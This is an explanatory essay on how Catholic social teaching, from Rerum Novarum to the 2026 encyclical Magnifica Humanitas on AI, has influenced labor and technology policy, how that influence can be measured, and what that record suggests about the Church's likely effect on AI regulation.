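# How Catholic social teaching has shaped labor and technology policy, and what that record suggests for AI

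## What Catholic social teaching is and how its influence can be measured

Catholic social teaching is the body of official Church teaching on work, property, the state, war and technology. Historians usually date it from 15 May 1891, when Pope Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, a letter on capital and labor in the industrial economies. Popes, bishops and Vatican departments have since extended it to nuclear weapons, in vitro fertilization, the environment and artificial intelligence. The latest major addition is *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter by Pope Leo XIV on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. Leo XIV signed it on 15 May 2026, and the Holy See Press Office, in *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), noted that the day was the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. (The Holy See is the central government of the Church.)

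The popes and bishops who issued these texts hoped to change how employers, soldiers, doctors and legislators behave. Whether they succeeded is an empirical question that researchers can study without deciding whether the teaching is true.

### Who teaches, and with what authority

An encyclical is a formal letter from a pope, usually addressed to the bishops, clergy and faithful of the whole Church (*A glossary of the types of Vatican documents*, 2022). Leo XIII addressed *Rerum Novarum* to the bishops alone, though he added that rulers, employers, the wealthy and workers would all have to act. In 1963, John XXIII addressed *Pacem in Terris* to all people of good will as well as the usual recipients. Encyclicals belong to a pope's ordinary teaching. According to *A Very Short Guide to Understanding the Scope, Purpose, and Doctrinal Weight*, in Church Life Journal, they carry considerable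 doctrinal weight but lack the formal legal status of papal bulls, the solemn sealed documents in which popes have declared dogmas and founded dioceses.

A council constitution comes from a general council, a meeting of the world's bishops with the pope. Only one such council has met since 1891, the Second Vatican Council of 1962 to 1965. Its main text on politics, economic life and war is *Gaudium et Spes* (Vatican, 1965).

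An instruction is a document that a Vatican department issues with the pope's approval. Strictly, it explains how to apply an existing Church rule, but departments have used the form more freely. One example is *Donum Vitae*, on human embryos and procreation, which the American bishops' conference (USCCB) lists as a 1987 instruction from the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, the department then responsible for doctrine.

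A pastoral letter comes from a single bishop or from a national conference of bishops. Under *Apostolos Suos* (John Paul II, 1998), a conference's doctrinal declaration counts as official teaching only if every member bishop approves it, or if two thirds of the voting bishops approve it in full assembly and Rome then confirms it. A committee of the conference cannot issue official teaching, even if the conference asks it to. A committee's letter to a legislature about a pending bill may therefore carry political weight, but it is not official teaching in this sense. The Church is still debating how much authority conferences should have. Cardinal Robert Prevost, who became Pope Leo XIV in 2025, told reporters in October 2024 that each conference needs some authority to work out what a doctrine means in its own country, but not the authority to reject the pope's teaching (America, 2024).

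Catholics owe these texts varying degrees of assent. The Second Vatican Council taught in *Lumen Gentium* (1964) that Catholics should give "religious assent" to bishops who teach on faith and morals in union with the pope, and especially to the pope himself, even when he is not speaking *ex cathedra*, that is, formally defining a doctrine for the whole Church. The council said that the character of a document, how often the pope repeats a teaching, and his manner of speaking help show how much weight he intends. Only doctrine that the pope defines as definitive, or that the bishops together with him hold as definitive, is infallible. No pope made an *ex cathedra* definition in any of the documents in the table below.

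Even a single Church document almost always contains statements that call for different degrees of assent, and sometimes observations that call for none, according to a guide by the Diocese of Charleston (2019). In *The Challenge of Peace* (National Conference of Catholic Bishops, 1983), their pastoral letter on nuclear weapons, the American bishops treated the immunity of non-combatants as a universally binding moral principle. They classed their opposition to the first use of nuclear weapons as a prudential judgment, which people of good will could dispute. They said such judgments were "not binding in conscience", though Catholics should take them seriously.

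Influence is hard to measure because the statements with the most authority are usually too general to settle a policy, and Catholics may, after honest thought, decline to follow the ones specific enough to become a statute or a military doctrine. A Catholic senator who accepted every principle in the 1983 letter and still voted against a no-first-use policy would not have disobeyed the bishops.

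### Why none of these documents binds a government

No government has to obey an encyclical, and the modern Church does not claim otherwise. *Gaudium et Spes*, a constitution of the Second Vatican Council, describes the Church and the political community as autonomous and independent, each in its own field. It says the Church should be free to teach its social doctrine, and to pass moral judgment on public matters when fundamental rights or the salvation of souls require it. It also accepts that citizens have every right to prefer different solutions. Catholic social teaching therefore appeals to the consciences of voters and officials, who decide for themselves whether and how to act on it.

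The Holy See has legal standing among states and can make treaties that bind other governments, because those governments agree to them too. On 31 July 2025, for example, it made an agreement with Italy about an agrivoltaic plant, which combines solar panels and farming on the same land. The Holy See Press Office's *Informative Note on the diplomatic relations of the Holy See* (2026) counts 184 states with which the Holy See has diplomatic relations, besides the European Union and the Sovereign Military Order of Malta. An encyclical is issued by the pope alone and does not bind governments as a treaty does. If a parliament enacts something that a pope recommended, the legal force comes from the parliament, so any claim of influence has to explain why the decision-makers acted as they did.

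### The recurring principles

The Vatican's *Compendium of the Social Doctrine of the Church* collects the teaching in one volume. The online version (Vatican, 2006) has a chapter on principles, with headings for the common good, the universal destination of goods, subsidiarity, participation and solidarity. Human dignity underlies all of them.

Human dignity is the worth that every person has regardless of usefulness, status or ability. The common good is the sum of social conditions that let people, families and associations develop fully. Solidarity is a steady commitment to the good of others, including strangers, and applies to institutions and nations as well as individuals. Subsidiarity is the principle that a larger body should not take over what a smaller one can do itself. The universal destination of goods is the idea that the earth's resources exist for everyone, so private property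 is legitimate but comes with duties toward people who have none.

These principles are not a policy program, and they can conflict. Leo XIII condemned the idea that the state may intrude into family life at will, and a few pages later called for the law and state authority to help the working classes "in due measure and degree". An opponent and a supporter of the same labor bill could both have quoted him accurately. Socialists, liberals and Protestants also speak of dignity and solidarity, so finding either word in a statute is very weak evidence that it came from a Catholic text. Subsidiarity is a better marker because the term comes from a narrower range of sources.

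### The main documents

| Year | Document | Form and issuer | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1891 | *Rerum Novarum* | Encyclical, Leo XIII | Rights and duties of capital and labor |
| 1931 | *Quadragesimo Anno* | Encyclical, Pius XI | Reconstruction of the social order; the classic statement of subsidiarity |
| 1963 | *Pacem in Terris* | Encyclical, John XXIII | Human rights, peace and disarmament |
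| 1965 | *Gaudium et Spes* | Council constitution, Second Vatican Council | The Church's relation to politics, the economy and war |
| 1968 | *Humanae Vitae* | Encyclical, Paul VI | Birth control |
| 1981 | *Laborem Exercens* | Encyclical, John Paul II | Human work and its priority over capital |
| 1983 | *The Challenge of Peace* | Pastoral letter, bishops of the United States | Nuclear war and deterrence |
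| 1987 | *Donum Vitae* | Instruction, Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith | Embryo research and assisted reproduction |
| 2015 | *Laudato Si'* | Encyclical, Francis | The environment and technological power |
| 2025 | *Antiqua et Nova* | Note, two Vatican departments | Artificial and human intelligence |
| 2026 | *Magnifica Humanitas* | Encyclical, Leo XIV | The human person in the time of AI |

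### What would count as a change

Influence could appear in law, public opinion or institutional practice, and a text can change one of these without changing the others.

A change in law means that a legislature, court, regulator or treaty conference adopted, repealed or altered a binding rule, and that without the teaching the rule would have been absent, later or different. Speeches that quote the pope and sympathetic bills that die in committee do not count. A bill that fails because Catholics opposed it also counts as a change, though researchers easily miss such cases because they leave no statute.

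Public opinion has changed if comparable samples of people answer the same question differently after the teaching, by more than sampling error could produce. Ideally, the difference is still there months later. Awareness has to be measured separately, because someone can hear of an encyclical and like the pope without changing their views. Private conduct does too, because people who tell a pollster they agree with a rule do not always follow it.

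Institutional practice covers what organizations, such as hospitals, unions, film studios and companies that build AI systems, do under rules they set themselves. A researcher looks for both a changed written rule and records showing that staff follow it. A company that signs a pledge and carries on as before has not changed its practice.

### The counterfactual problem

A text caused an event if the event would not have happened, or not in the same way, without the text. Nobody can observe that alternative history, called the counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it from other evidence.

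The influence of Catholic social teaching is unusually hard to measure because popes and bishops tend to write about a subject once it is already urgent. Leo XIII observed in the first paragraph of Rerum Novarum that "popular meetings, legislatures, and rulers of nations" were already busy with the labor question. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops opened its 1983 letter by saying that fear of nuclear war was almost tangible. So when a labor law follows an encyclical, or opinion on the arms race shifts after a pastoral letter, the order of events doesn't show that the document caused the change, because the agitation that prompted the document may also have produced the result.

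Outside opinion can also shape Catholic teaching. The American bishops consulted European bishops and the Holy See in January 1983, four months before they issued their letter, and wrote that the drafting had shown them how strongly Catholics disagreed about the facts. When a text has absorbed outside opinion, readers may mistake the resulting agreement for evidence that the text persuaded people. The publication date is also an imprecise starting point for measuring influence. American newspapers were covering drafts of the letter in 1982, so some of its effect, if it had one, came before publication.

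### Four kinds of evidence

One way to judge whether a law would have been different without Catholic social teaching is to study how it was drafted. A historian looks for a drafter who had read the encyclical, letters or committee papers that mention it, and wording that had no other likely source. Political scientists call this process tracing. It works better for laws than for public opinion, because laws have few authors and those authors leave papers. At its best, it can show that an idea in a particular clause came from a particular passage, but it is weaker at showing whether the clause would have been written anyway. A minister who has already decided on a minimum wage may quote the pope to win over Catholic voters, leaving a quotation in the archive that had no effect on the decision. The strongest evidence comes from documents written before the decision, especially those that show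 a drafter choosing between options and giving the teaching as the reason.

When data are available over time, a researcher can compare figures from before and after an event, using a control group to estimate what would have happened without it. In an invented example, a country's bishops issue a letter supporting a legal limit on night work, and pollsters ask Catholics and non-Catholics about such a limit three months before the letter and three months after it.

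| Support for the limit (invented figures) | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catholics | 40% | 52% | +12 points |
| Non-Catholics | 35% | 43% | +8 points |

Catholic support rose by 12 points over the six months, to 52 percent. Support among non-Catholics rose by 8 points over the same period, perhaps because of a factory accident in the news. If Catholic support would also have risen by 8 points without the letter, it would have reached 48 percent, so the letter's estimated effect is 12 − 8 = 4 points. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences.

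The 4-point estimate assumes that support would have changed equally in both groups without the letter. Earlier polls provide a partial check. If Catholic support had already been rising 3 points faster than non-Catholic support in each previous half year, only 1 of the 4 points can be attributed to the letter. The estimate could just as easily be too low, because bishops often write for the general public as well as for Catholics, as the American bishops openly did in 1983. If the letter itself raised non-Catholic support by 2 points, the background trend was 6 points, and the letter's effect on Catholics was 6 points rather than 4.

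Sample size also matters. With 1,000 people in each group in each poll, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 4-point estimate runs from about −2 to +10, which includes no effect. With 10,000 in each, it narrows to roughly +2 to +6. Ordinary national polls are closer to the smaller size, or below it once the pollster splits the sample by religion, so they could easily miss a real effect of a few points. A null result from such a poll rules out little more than a large effect.

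Every country receives the same encyclical at about the same time, so the text alone cannot explain why one country legislated and its neighbor did not. Countries differ in the channels through which the teaching can reach policy: the share of Catholics in the population, the strength of the unions, parties, hospitals and schools that stand between the Church and the state, and the access that bishops have to ministers. If countries with strong channels consistently adopted the recommended policy sooner, that is some evidence that the teaching mattered where those channels existed. But there are few countries to compare, and they also differ in wealth, in wars, and in how early they industrialized. A heavily Catholic country may have passed a family allowance because it had strong Catholic parties, or because it was losing population and its generals were worried. Comparing regions under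 one national government removes some of these differences but leaves out the teaching's influence on national law.

Survey experiments make groups comparable by assigning people to them at random. A good design has three groups. One reads nothing, another reads an argument for, say, human review of automated decisions, and a third reads the same argument with the pope's name on it. The difference between the first two groups measures the argument's effect, and the difference between the last two measures what the pope's name adds. Because assignment is random, a chance news event affects all the groups alike.

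The survey experiment provides the cleanest causal evidence available on opinion, but it covers a narrow range of conditions. Participants read the message attentively because it is part of the survey, and they usually answer within minutes. Outside the survey, most people never read an encyclical. If they encounter it at all, it is as a headline or a few lines in a sermon, alongside opposing arguments. Some participants will also have already heard the pope's view, which shrinks the measured effect. And no survey of the public can measure the effect of a conversation between a bishop and a government minister.

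## Four views of what the encyclicals have changed

Popes, historians and political scientists disagree about how much Catholic social teaching has influenced policy, and their answers fall into four groups. On the *formation view*, the encyclicals built up Catholic unions, parties and study circles, and those movements then made law. On the *ratification view*, popes endorsed reforms that states, unions and socialists had already begun. On the *access view*, the teaching changes policy only where the Church has its own organizations or a direct share in government. On the *filter view*, people interpret the teaching through their existing political loyalties, so it divides them or lowers the Church's standing with some of them. Someone can hold one view about labor law and another about nuclear weapons without contradiction.

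### The formation view: the teaching built movements that made law

Leo XIV holds this view, writing in paragraph 155 of *Magnifica Humanitas* that initiatives inspired by the teaching "contributed decisively to improving labor legislation". Pius XI argued for it most fully in *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), which he issued for the fortieth anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*.

He wrote that before 1891, Catholics who wanted labor reform met suspicion and obstruction from other Catholics. In his account, a papal letter supporting them overcame much of that resistance. Priests and lay people then founded associations of workers, craftsmen and farmers, and organized courses, congresses and study groups. These taught workers the rights of their class and prepared some of them to lead it. Catholics became prominent advocates of social policy in parliaments, and clergy proposed bills and pressed for their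 enforcement. The result was "a new branch of law" that protected workers' health, wages, homes and families, with special concern for women and children.

Pius said Catholics could join secular unions where local laws or politics ruled out Catholic ones, provided that a religious association ran alongside the union and trained them to influence it.

Pius also claimed a wider and vaguer effect. He wrote that Leo XIII's principles had gradually entered the thinking of non-Catholics, and that the labor standards statesmen agreed on after the First World War matched Leo's so closely "as to seem consciously taken therefrom". This resemblance is weak evidence of influence, since unions and socialists had been demanding many of the same standards for decades.

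American admirers of the encyclical made similar claims. According to the Christian History Institute's *Avoiding shipwrecks*, hundreds of labor unions promoted the letter as an endorsement of their aims, and the US commissioner of labor credited it with "an immense influence in steadying the public mind". That was the commissioner's impression, though, and it concerned public opinion rather than legislation. The Catholic Labor Network's *Happy Birthday, Rerum Novarum!* notes that Leo endorsed the right to organize decades before Congress did so in the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. The gap was 44 years (the network gives 42, because it misdates the encyclical to 1893). The timing shows that Leo wasn't copying Congress, but other events in those years, above all the Depression, could also explain the Act.

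If the formation view is right, historians should find that Catholic unions and parties grew soon after 1891 and that their members helped draft labor laws. Countries with strong Catholic movements should have passed labor laws earlier, or passed more generous ones, than similar countries without such movements. Changes in opinion should last, because the organizations keep teaching.

The Keystone Research Center's *The Worker and the Pope* quotes Leo XIV offering the Church's social teaching in response to "another industrial revolution" and to developments in artificial intelligence. On this view, his encyclical will matter if unions, engineers and Catholic universities organize around it and send people into legislatures and standards bodies. Pius was describing forty years of such work, but AI systems now change within months.

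### The ratification view: the Church approved what others had begun

Ömer Koç (2026), in *The Belated Manifesto Of Catholic Social Teaching*, described *Rerum Novarum* as the late response of an institution that felt threatened. Friedrich Engels had published a study of the misery of urban workers in 1845, and novelists such as Dickens and Zola had made the subject familiar to readers. Catholics had taken it up too. In the 1850s, Roman Jesuits published their concerns about the exploitation of workers. In 1864, the German bishop Emmanuel von Ketteler called the labor question the central social problem of the century. In the 1880s, the Fribourg Union, a circle of Catholic thinkers, rejected the idea that a wage is simply whatever an employer and a worker agree on. Koç judged that Ketteler had already worked out every main theme of the encyclical, and that Leo XIII's contribution was to give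 scattered movements a center and international standing.

Koç attributed the timing of Leo's encyclical to fear. Socialism was drawing workers away from the Church, often into atheism, and new sects were attracting the poor with a proletarian Jesus. Koç concluded that Leo's main aim was to preserve the authority of the Church and the papacy. That may be so, but his motive is little evidence of the encyclical's effects, since a pope who writes to protect his institution can still change the law.

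Koç wrote mostly about ideas and motives. The ratification view applies to law only if governments were already legislating on labor and would have continued without the encyclical. The first condition is not in dispute. Britain had factory acts and Germany had compulsory sickness insurance before 1891, and Pius XI himself conceded that some rulers had acted before Leo wrote. He claimed only that governments did more, and more thoroughly, afterwards.

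Other writers reject the charge of lateness altogether. *Debs Is Different*, an essay from the Intercollegiate Studies Institute, a conservative American educational organization, calls it a distortion to say that the Church was catching up with more enlightened reformers. Some of Koç's own evidence supports the essay. Ketteler, a bishop, published his book on the labor question 27 years before *Rerum Novarum*, so the charge holds for Rome but not for Catholics in Germany.

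A pope's approval could have sped up reform even though it came late and he invented none of the laws. If Catholic employers, priests and voters had been holding reform back, his telling them to stop would have made the laws pass sooner. How much this mattered depends on how much Catholic resistance there was, which the dates of the laws alone cannot establish.

Someone who holds the ratification view expects the main labor laws to begin before 1891 and their pace not to change afterward, with Protestant and secular governments acting as early as Catholic ones. On AI, they would point out that the European Union wrote human oversight into its AI Act in 2024, two years before Leo XIV signed his encyclical. They would expect later rules to come from similar places, with officials quoting the pope in support. An oversight rule whose drafters demonstrably took it from a Vatican text would be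 a good counterexample.

### The access view: teaching works where the Church has a way in

The political scientist Anna Grzymala-Busse set out the most developed version of this view in a book, *Nations under God* (2015), and an article, *Weapons of the Meek* (2016). She began by asking why the Church got much more of what it wanted from Irish governments than from Italian ones, when in both countries over 90 percent of people called themselves Catholic and more than half attended services more than once a month. Popular demand could not be the reason, because most people in every country she examined rejected church influence on politics, including 72 percent in Ireland and 81 percent in Poland.

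Her explanation rests on moral authority, the public's belief that a church represents the interest of the whole nation. Moral authority differs from piety, though a church that few people attend is unlikely to have it. It usually comes from a church's history. The Irish and Polish churches had sided with the nation against foreign rule. The Vatican had opposed the unification of Italy, so the Italian church could never claim to speak for the Italian nation, however many Italians went to Mass.

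A church with high moral authority can sometimes obtain institutional access, meaning a direct and often unpublicized role in making policy. Bishops may sit on joint commissions with members of parliament, comment on draft bills or vet officials, or the church may run schools and hospitals with public money. Governments dislike sharing power this way, but they agree to it when they fear that the state or the regime will not survive without the church's support, for example just after independence or during unrest. In return, the bishops urge patience and do not denounce the new order. Moral authority alone is not enough to gain this access. Croats widely admired their church in the 1990s, but Franjo Tudjman's government did not need its help to survive and gave it no such role.

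The more familiar route is an alliance with a political party, in which the church delivers votes and the party delivers laws. Grzymala-Busse thinks this works out badly for the church. The party may lose, or it may win and break its promises. The alliance also erodes the church's moral authority. Politicians value a church because people of every party trust it to speak for the nation. Once bishops campaign for one party, supporters of the others have reason to see the church as another faction. It can then no longer calm a divided public, so the next government has little reason to consult it. Weak churches turn to parties because they cannot get access, and the alliance weakens them further. In her account, public teaching does not do this damage as long as the bishops can credibly ground it in theology and the national interest.

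The founders of the Irish state believed they could not govern against the Church. John Charles McQuaid, a future archbishop of Dublin, advised the drafters of the 1937 constitution, which prohibited divorce, and the Church came to run 96 percent of primary schools. Both main parties accepted the Church's influence, so the bishops had no need to back either. Voters repealed the divorce ban in 1995, after revelations of child abuse in church-run institutions had badly damaged the Church's standing.

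In Italy the Church mobilized voters for the Christian Democrats from 1948 until the party collapsed in 1993–94. The party won an absolute majority in 1948 but brought smaller secular parties into government to reduce pressure from the clergy. It then built patronage networks, especially in the south, and depended less on the Church. Italians voted to keep divorce legal in 1974 and abortion legal in 1981.

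Grzymala-Busse tested the argument on 29 mostly Christian democracies. She gave churches up to two points in each of five fields (abortion, divorce, education, same-sex marriage and stem cell research), one for setting the terms of debate and one for getting the policy they wanted. Ireland scored 8 out of 10 and Italy 4, against an average of 3.4. Countries where a church had institutional access scored 1.3 to 2.2 points higher than those without, after controlling for church attendance, national income, the Catholic share of the population and how closely religion was tied to national identity. Party alliances made almost no difference, with estimates of −0.1 and +0.1.

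These results are less decisive than they look. With so few countries, the 95 percent confidence interval for party alliances runs from roughly −1.6 to +1.4, so an alliance could still add a full point. In her own breakdown, access accounted for only 28 percent of the link between moral authority and influence. She also counted a church as having access if it ran a publicly funded sector such as education, and counted state funding of church schools as a policy success, so her measures of access and influence partly overlap.

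Most important for this question, all five fields concern family life, schooling or embryos, and none concerns wages. Grzymala-Busse notes that religious voters tend to care more about their finances than about morality. That makes them unreliable allies for bishops on divorce, but they might hold a Christian party to its promise on a minimum wage. Unions and parties could therefore have been effective channels for the Church's labor teaching even if they were poor ones for its other teaching.

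On the access view, the Church is unlikely to have much influence over AI policy. Grzymala-Busse writes that governments may never give a church access in fields that arise after its moral authority has declined, and AI is such a field in Ireland and much of Europe. In the United States, no single church can claim to represent the nation, and AI companies do not need the support of bishops to stay in business. A government facing serious unrest over lost jobs might still grant access, since it would want someone to urge calm. Otherwise, the Church's surest influence would be over the AI systems that its own schools and hospitals buy.

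### The filter view: people hear what their politics lets them hear

Janine G. Drake's *What Rerum Novarum Did and Did Not Do* describes how American union and business leaders used the encyclical for opposing ends. Union leaders told workers that the pope supported fair wages and healthy conditions. Business leaders used it during the Red Scares, especially in 1917–1920 and 1945–1955, to discredit socialist demands as "materialistic" and "atheistic". Both uses had a basis in the text, because Leo defended workers' associations and condemned socialism. Drake concludes that the encyclical helped unions win public recognition, but that its rejection of socialism is partly to blame for labor's difficulty in extending its power beyond the workplace.

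The dispute over John A. Ryan, an American priest and economist who campaigned for a living wage, followed the same pattern. The Intercollegiate Studies Institute essay agrees with the historian Eric Foner that Ryan bent the encyclical to his own politics, but accuses Foner of glossing over the encyclical's attack on socialism. The accusation may be fair, but one would expect it from a conservative organization.

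On the filter view, most people know an encyclical only at second hand, usually through a newspaper, union, employer or politician they already trust. That source picks the lines that suit it, so each side comes away with its opinions confirmed. If a pope writes too plainly for anyone to quote selectively, listeners who disagree must either change their minds or think less of him, and thinking less of him is easier. Grzymala-Busse thinks a church can teach in public without loss if it stays out of party politics, whereas on the filter view an unwelcome message harms the church even if no bishop ever endorses a candidate.

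Drake's evidence shows how people used Leo's letter, but not whether it persuaded anyone. An employer who quoted Leo against socialists may have convinced many Catholic workers or none. The letter could also have had an effect even though both sides quoted it. A business leader who relied on Leo's authority against socialism would have found it awkward to reject his defense of unions in the same speech, so the letter could have shifted what both sides had to accept. Polls test persuasion more directly, and the surveys taken around *Laudato Si'*, Pope Francis's 2015 encyclical on the environment, come closest to such a test. If the filter view is right, average Catholic opinion should barely have moved, the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning Catholics should have grown, and some of those who disagreed should have lost confidence in the pope.

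On this view, people who want strict AI rules will quote Leo XIV on human oversight, and people who distrust central regulators will quote the Church on subsidiarity. This selective reading should be much less common when a pope speaks before the parties have taken fixed positions.

### Where the views part

Much of the evidence fits more than one view. A Catholic union that lobbied for a wage law fits both the formation view and the access view, and a minister who quoted the pope fits all four. Only cases where the views lead to different expectations can help distinguish them.

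Conduct inside organizations is one of these. Grindon (2021), a National Catholic Reporter article on an event for the 130th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, reports that speakers complained of weak support for unions, and even union busting, at Catholic institutions. These complaints do not establish how common the practice is, but they suggest that Catholic teaching and ownership may not be enough to ensure good treatment of unions. That makes it unsafe to assume that a rule will hold in a company or laboratory over which the Church has no authority.

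Nuclear weapons are another hard case, because governments that have them consider them vital to national survival. Pius XI wrote before they existed, and Grzymala-Busse's index does not cover them, so the entries on nuclear weapons below are inferences from each view's reasoning.

| Point in dispute | Formation | Ratification | Access | Filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who moved first on labor law? | Some states acted early; Catholic movements drove the broader laws after 1891 | States, unions and socialists | Less important than who had a share in drafting | Reformers and their opponents, who then quoted the pope selectively |
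| Are intermediaries necessary? | Yes for most laws, though ideas also spread without them | No; reform would have come anyway | Yes, and quiet access works better than party alliances | They spread the teaching but bend it to their own politics |
| Does teaching restrain states on matters they think vital? | Possibly, over decades, through voters and officials | Only where states already want restraint | Only if the government needs the Church's support to survive | No; Catholics divide along party lines |
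| Does opinion move and stay moved? | Yes, where organizations keep teaching | It follows the general trend | Policy can change without it | Little on average, with shifts in opposite directions |
| Do rules hold in bodies the Church does not own? | Yes, if people trained in the teaching work there | Only if the rule already suits the body | Only while the Church has a say in how the body is run | Only while the members' politics agree with the rule |
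| Does AI offer a comparable opening? | Yes, if movements form quickly enough | No; others are already writing the rules | Rarely, outside Catholic institutions | Perhaps, until the parties take sides |

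## Did Rerum Novarum change European labor law or follow it?

When Leo XIII published *Rerum Novarum* in May 1891, Britain had limited children's hours in textile mills for more than half a century, and German workers already had compulsory insurance against sickness, accidents and old age. Almost every protective measure he asked for was already law somewhere in Europe. His letter could still have brought such laws sooner to countries that lacked them, given them a distinctive form, or helped build the organizations that later wrote them. The dates give little evidence that it brought laws sooner. There is better evidence that Catholic organizations shaped the form of the laws, though some of those organizations were already active before the letter.

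### What Leo XIII asked for and what he rejected

Leo XIII argued that labor is personal, because a worker's strength belongs to him, and also necessary, because he cannot live without using it. If it were only personal, he could accept any wage, or none. But everyone has a duty to stay alive, and the poor can do so only by earning, so they have a right to earn enough to live on. Leo concluded that employer and worker may bargain freely, but that the wage must be enough to support "a frugal and well-behaved wage-earner". A worker who takes less because he has no alternative is "the victim of force and injustice".

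Leo did not clearly say whether the wage floor had to cover a family. He said only that a man who could comfortably support his wife and children would be able to save. Pius XI settled the point in 1931, writing that the wage must support the worker and his family. He praised employers who raised pay as family burdens grew, but he also told those who set wages to consider whether the wages would ruin the firm or cause unemployment.

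Leo wanted Sunday rest, shorter hours for miners, and no children in factories until their bodies and minds had developed. He thought women unsuited to some occupations and by nature "fitted for home-work". He believed the state had to step in when a class suffered harm that nothing else could prevent, but that the law should go no further than needed to remedy the harm. For wages, hours and factory hygiene he preferred boards or workers' associations, with the state called on if needed. He held that forming associations was a natural right, and he urged Christian workers to found their own where existing unions endangered their faith.

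Leo XIII rejected common ownership, the belief that classes are natural enemies, and taxes heavy enough to drain private property. He treated strikes as an evil that better laws should prevent and wanted the authorities to restrain agitators.

Leo specified no maximum hours, minimum age or wage rate, so a legislator who wanted to follow him had to find the numbers elsewhere. He also did not ask for compulsory insurance, the largest innovation in social policy of his time. Instead, he praised wealthy Catholics who paid for voluntary insurance societies.

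### What was already law in 1891

Britain's Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills and sent inspectors to enforce the rule. An 1847 act limited women and young people in the mills to ten hours a day. Prussia restricted child labor in 1839 and France in 1841, and in 1877 Switzerland set an eleven-hour limit for all factory workers. The German chancellor Otto von Bismarck, who hoped to win workers away from the socialists, introduced compulsory insurance against sickness in 1883, accidents in 1884, and disability and old age in 1889.

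Catholics helped pass some of the early laws. According to Beyer's *The Rise of Modern Catholic Social Teaching*, Ketteler gave the German bishops a list of remedies in 1869: an end to child labor, limits on the working day, Sunday rest, the elimination of unsafe workplaces, care for disabled workers, separation of the sexes at work, and state inspection of factories. The list is more specific than Leo's, which came 22 years later and did not mention inspectors. In 1877 Ketteler's nephew, Ferdinand von Galen, took several of these demands to the German parliament on behalf of the Centre Party, the party of German Catholics. Bismarck disliked factory regulation, and the bill failed. In Austria, Catholic conservatives were part of the majority that introduced an eleven-hour limit for factory workers in 1885, when the Catholic writer Karl von Vogelsang was campaigning for such laws.

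The Centre Party also influenced Bismarck's insurance laws, mostly by resisting them. Bismarck wanted a central imperial office and a subsidy from the imperial treasury for accident insurance. The Centre and many liberals objected to so much state power, and the 1884 law left the scheme to associations of employers in each industry. Most Centre deputies voted against old-age insurance in 1889, partly because it included an imperial subsidy. Catholic politicians were already applying something like subsidiarity decades before Pius XI gave it its classic statement, and it first affected social insurance by limiting the role of the state.

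Leo drew on this movement. Beyer names the Fribourg Union among Leo's influences, along with the French workers' pilgrimages to Rome led by the factory owner Léon Harmel and Cardinal Manning's support for the London dock strikers in 1889. In 1887, Cardinal James Gibbons of Baltimore had persuaded Leo not to condemn the Knights of Labor, a large American union with many Catholic members.

The German Workers' Protection Act is dated 1 June 1891, seventeen days after Rerum Novarum, but it grew out of decrees that Emperor Wilhelm II issued in February 1890, and the Reichstag had finished its work on the bill before the encyclical appeared. The act gave industrial workers a right to Sunday rest, limited women in factories to eleven hours a day, and banned most factory work for children under 13. Catholic influence on it came through men like Franz Hitze, a priest who had sat in the Reichstag as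 a social policy specialist since 1884.

### Whether the pace changed after 1891

| Country | Labor laws before the encyclical | Labor laws after it | Who governed when the later laws passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | Insurance against sickness (1883), accidents (1884), disability and old age (1889) | Workers' Protection Act (June 1891), unemployment insurance (1927) | The emperor's ministers in 1891; a coalition under a Catholic chancellor in 1927 |
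| Belgium | Wages in cash (1887), limits on women's and children's work (1889) | Subsidized pensions (1900), accident compensation (1903), Sunday rest (1905) | The Catholic Party alone |
| Netherlands | Ban on factory work under 12 (1874), limits on hours for women and the young (1889) | Accident insurance (1901), disability insurance (1913), eight-hour day (1919) | Liberals in 1901; Protestant and Catholic coalitions in 1913 and 1919 |
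| Italy | Ban on factory work under 9 (1886) | Accident insurance (1898), stricter limits for women and children (1902), weekly rest (1907) | Liberals, with most Catholics under papal instruction not to vote |

If the encyclical sped up legislation, the effect should be clearest in Belgium, where the Catholic Party governed without a break from 1884 to 1914. Italy's liberal governments, by contrast, were in open conflict with the papacy, which had told Catholics to stay out of national elections. Both countries industrialized and had growing socialist movements. Germany enacted compensation or insurance for industrial accidents in 1884, Austria in 1887, Britain in 1897, France and Italy in 1898, and the Netherlands in 1901. Belgium, the only one of the seven with an uninterrupted Catholic government, was last, in 1903.

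Belgian labor law also shows no clear break in 1891. The government passed its first modern labor laws after riots in the Walloon coalfields in 1886, five years before the encyclical. The next burst of legislation followed the election of 1894, the first in which all adult men could vote, which brought many socialists into parliament. Leo's letter may have made the later laws easier for Catholic deputies to accept, but it is hard to see any effect on when they passed.

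The eight-hour day spread even more evenly across political lines. Revolutionary socialists introduced it in Germany in November 1918, a secular republican government did so in France in April 1919, and the labor minister Piet Aalberse followed in the Netherlands later that year. Aalberse, a Catholic who had spent years promoting Leo's teaching, had a religious reason for the reform. The others acted for secular reasons, and governments across Europe feared revolution in 1919.

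The economic historian Karl Polanyi noticed the same pattern in 1944. In a passage quoted in Manow and van Kersbergen's *The impact of class coalitions, cleavage structures and church–state conflicts* (2006), he observed that Catholics and Social Democrats in Germany, the Church's most militant supporters in Austria, and ardent anticlericals in France all enacted "almost identical laws". He argued that a free market in labor does so much damage that every society ends up restraining it. Manow and van Kersbergen think this explains why protection came everywhere but not why it took such different forms. They also point out that much early legislation in Italy and France was anticlerical in purpose, because liberals wanted the state to take over welfare work that the Church regarded as its own.

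Belgium's legislation does look Catholic in form. Its pension law of 1900 subsidized workers who saved voluntarily, often through mutual societies, and Belgium did not make pension insurance compulsory for workers until 1924. This fits Leo's preference for associations backed by the state. But liberals elsewhere also favored voluntary schemes, so the law is only modest evidence of his influence.

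Beyer repeats the larger claim that in France, the Catholic worker circles founded by Albert de Mun and René La Tour du Pin helped shape laws on unions, pensions, hours and child labor. The circles had about 50,000 members by 1884, and de Mun argued for such laws in parliament. But France legalized unions in 1884 under a republican government that was at odds with the Church, and republican majorities passed the later laws. The circles probably made some Catholic conservatives more willing to vote for reform, but they did not control the outcome.

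### Christian unions

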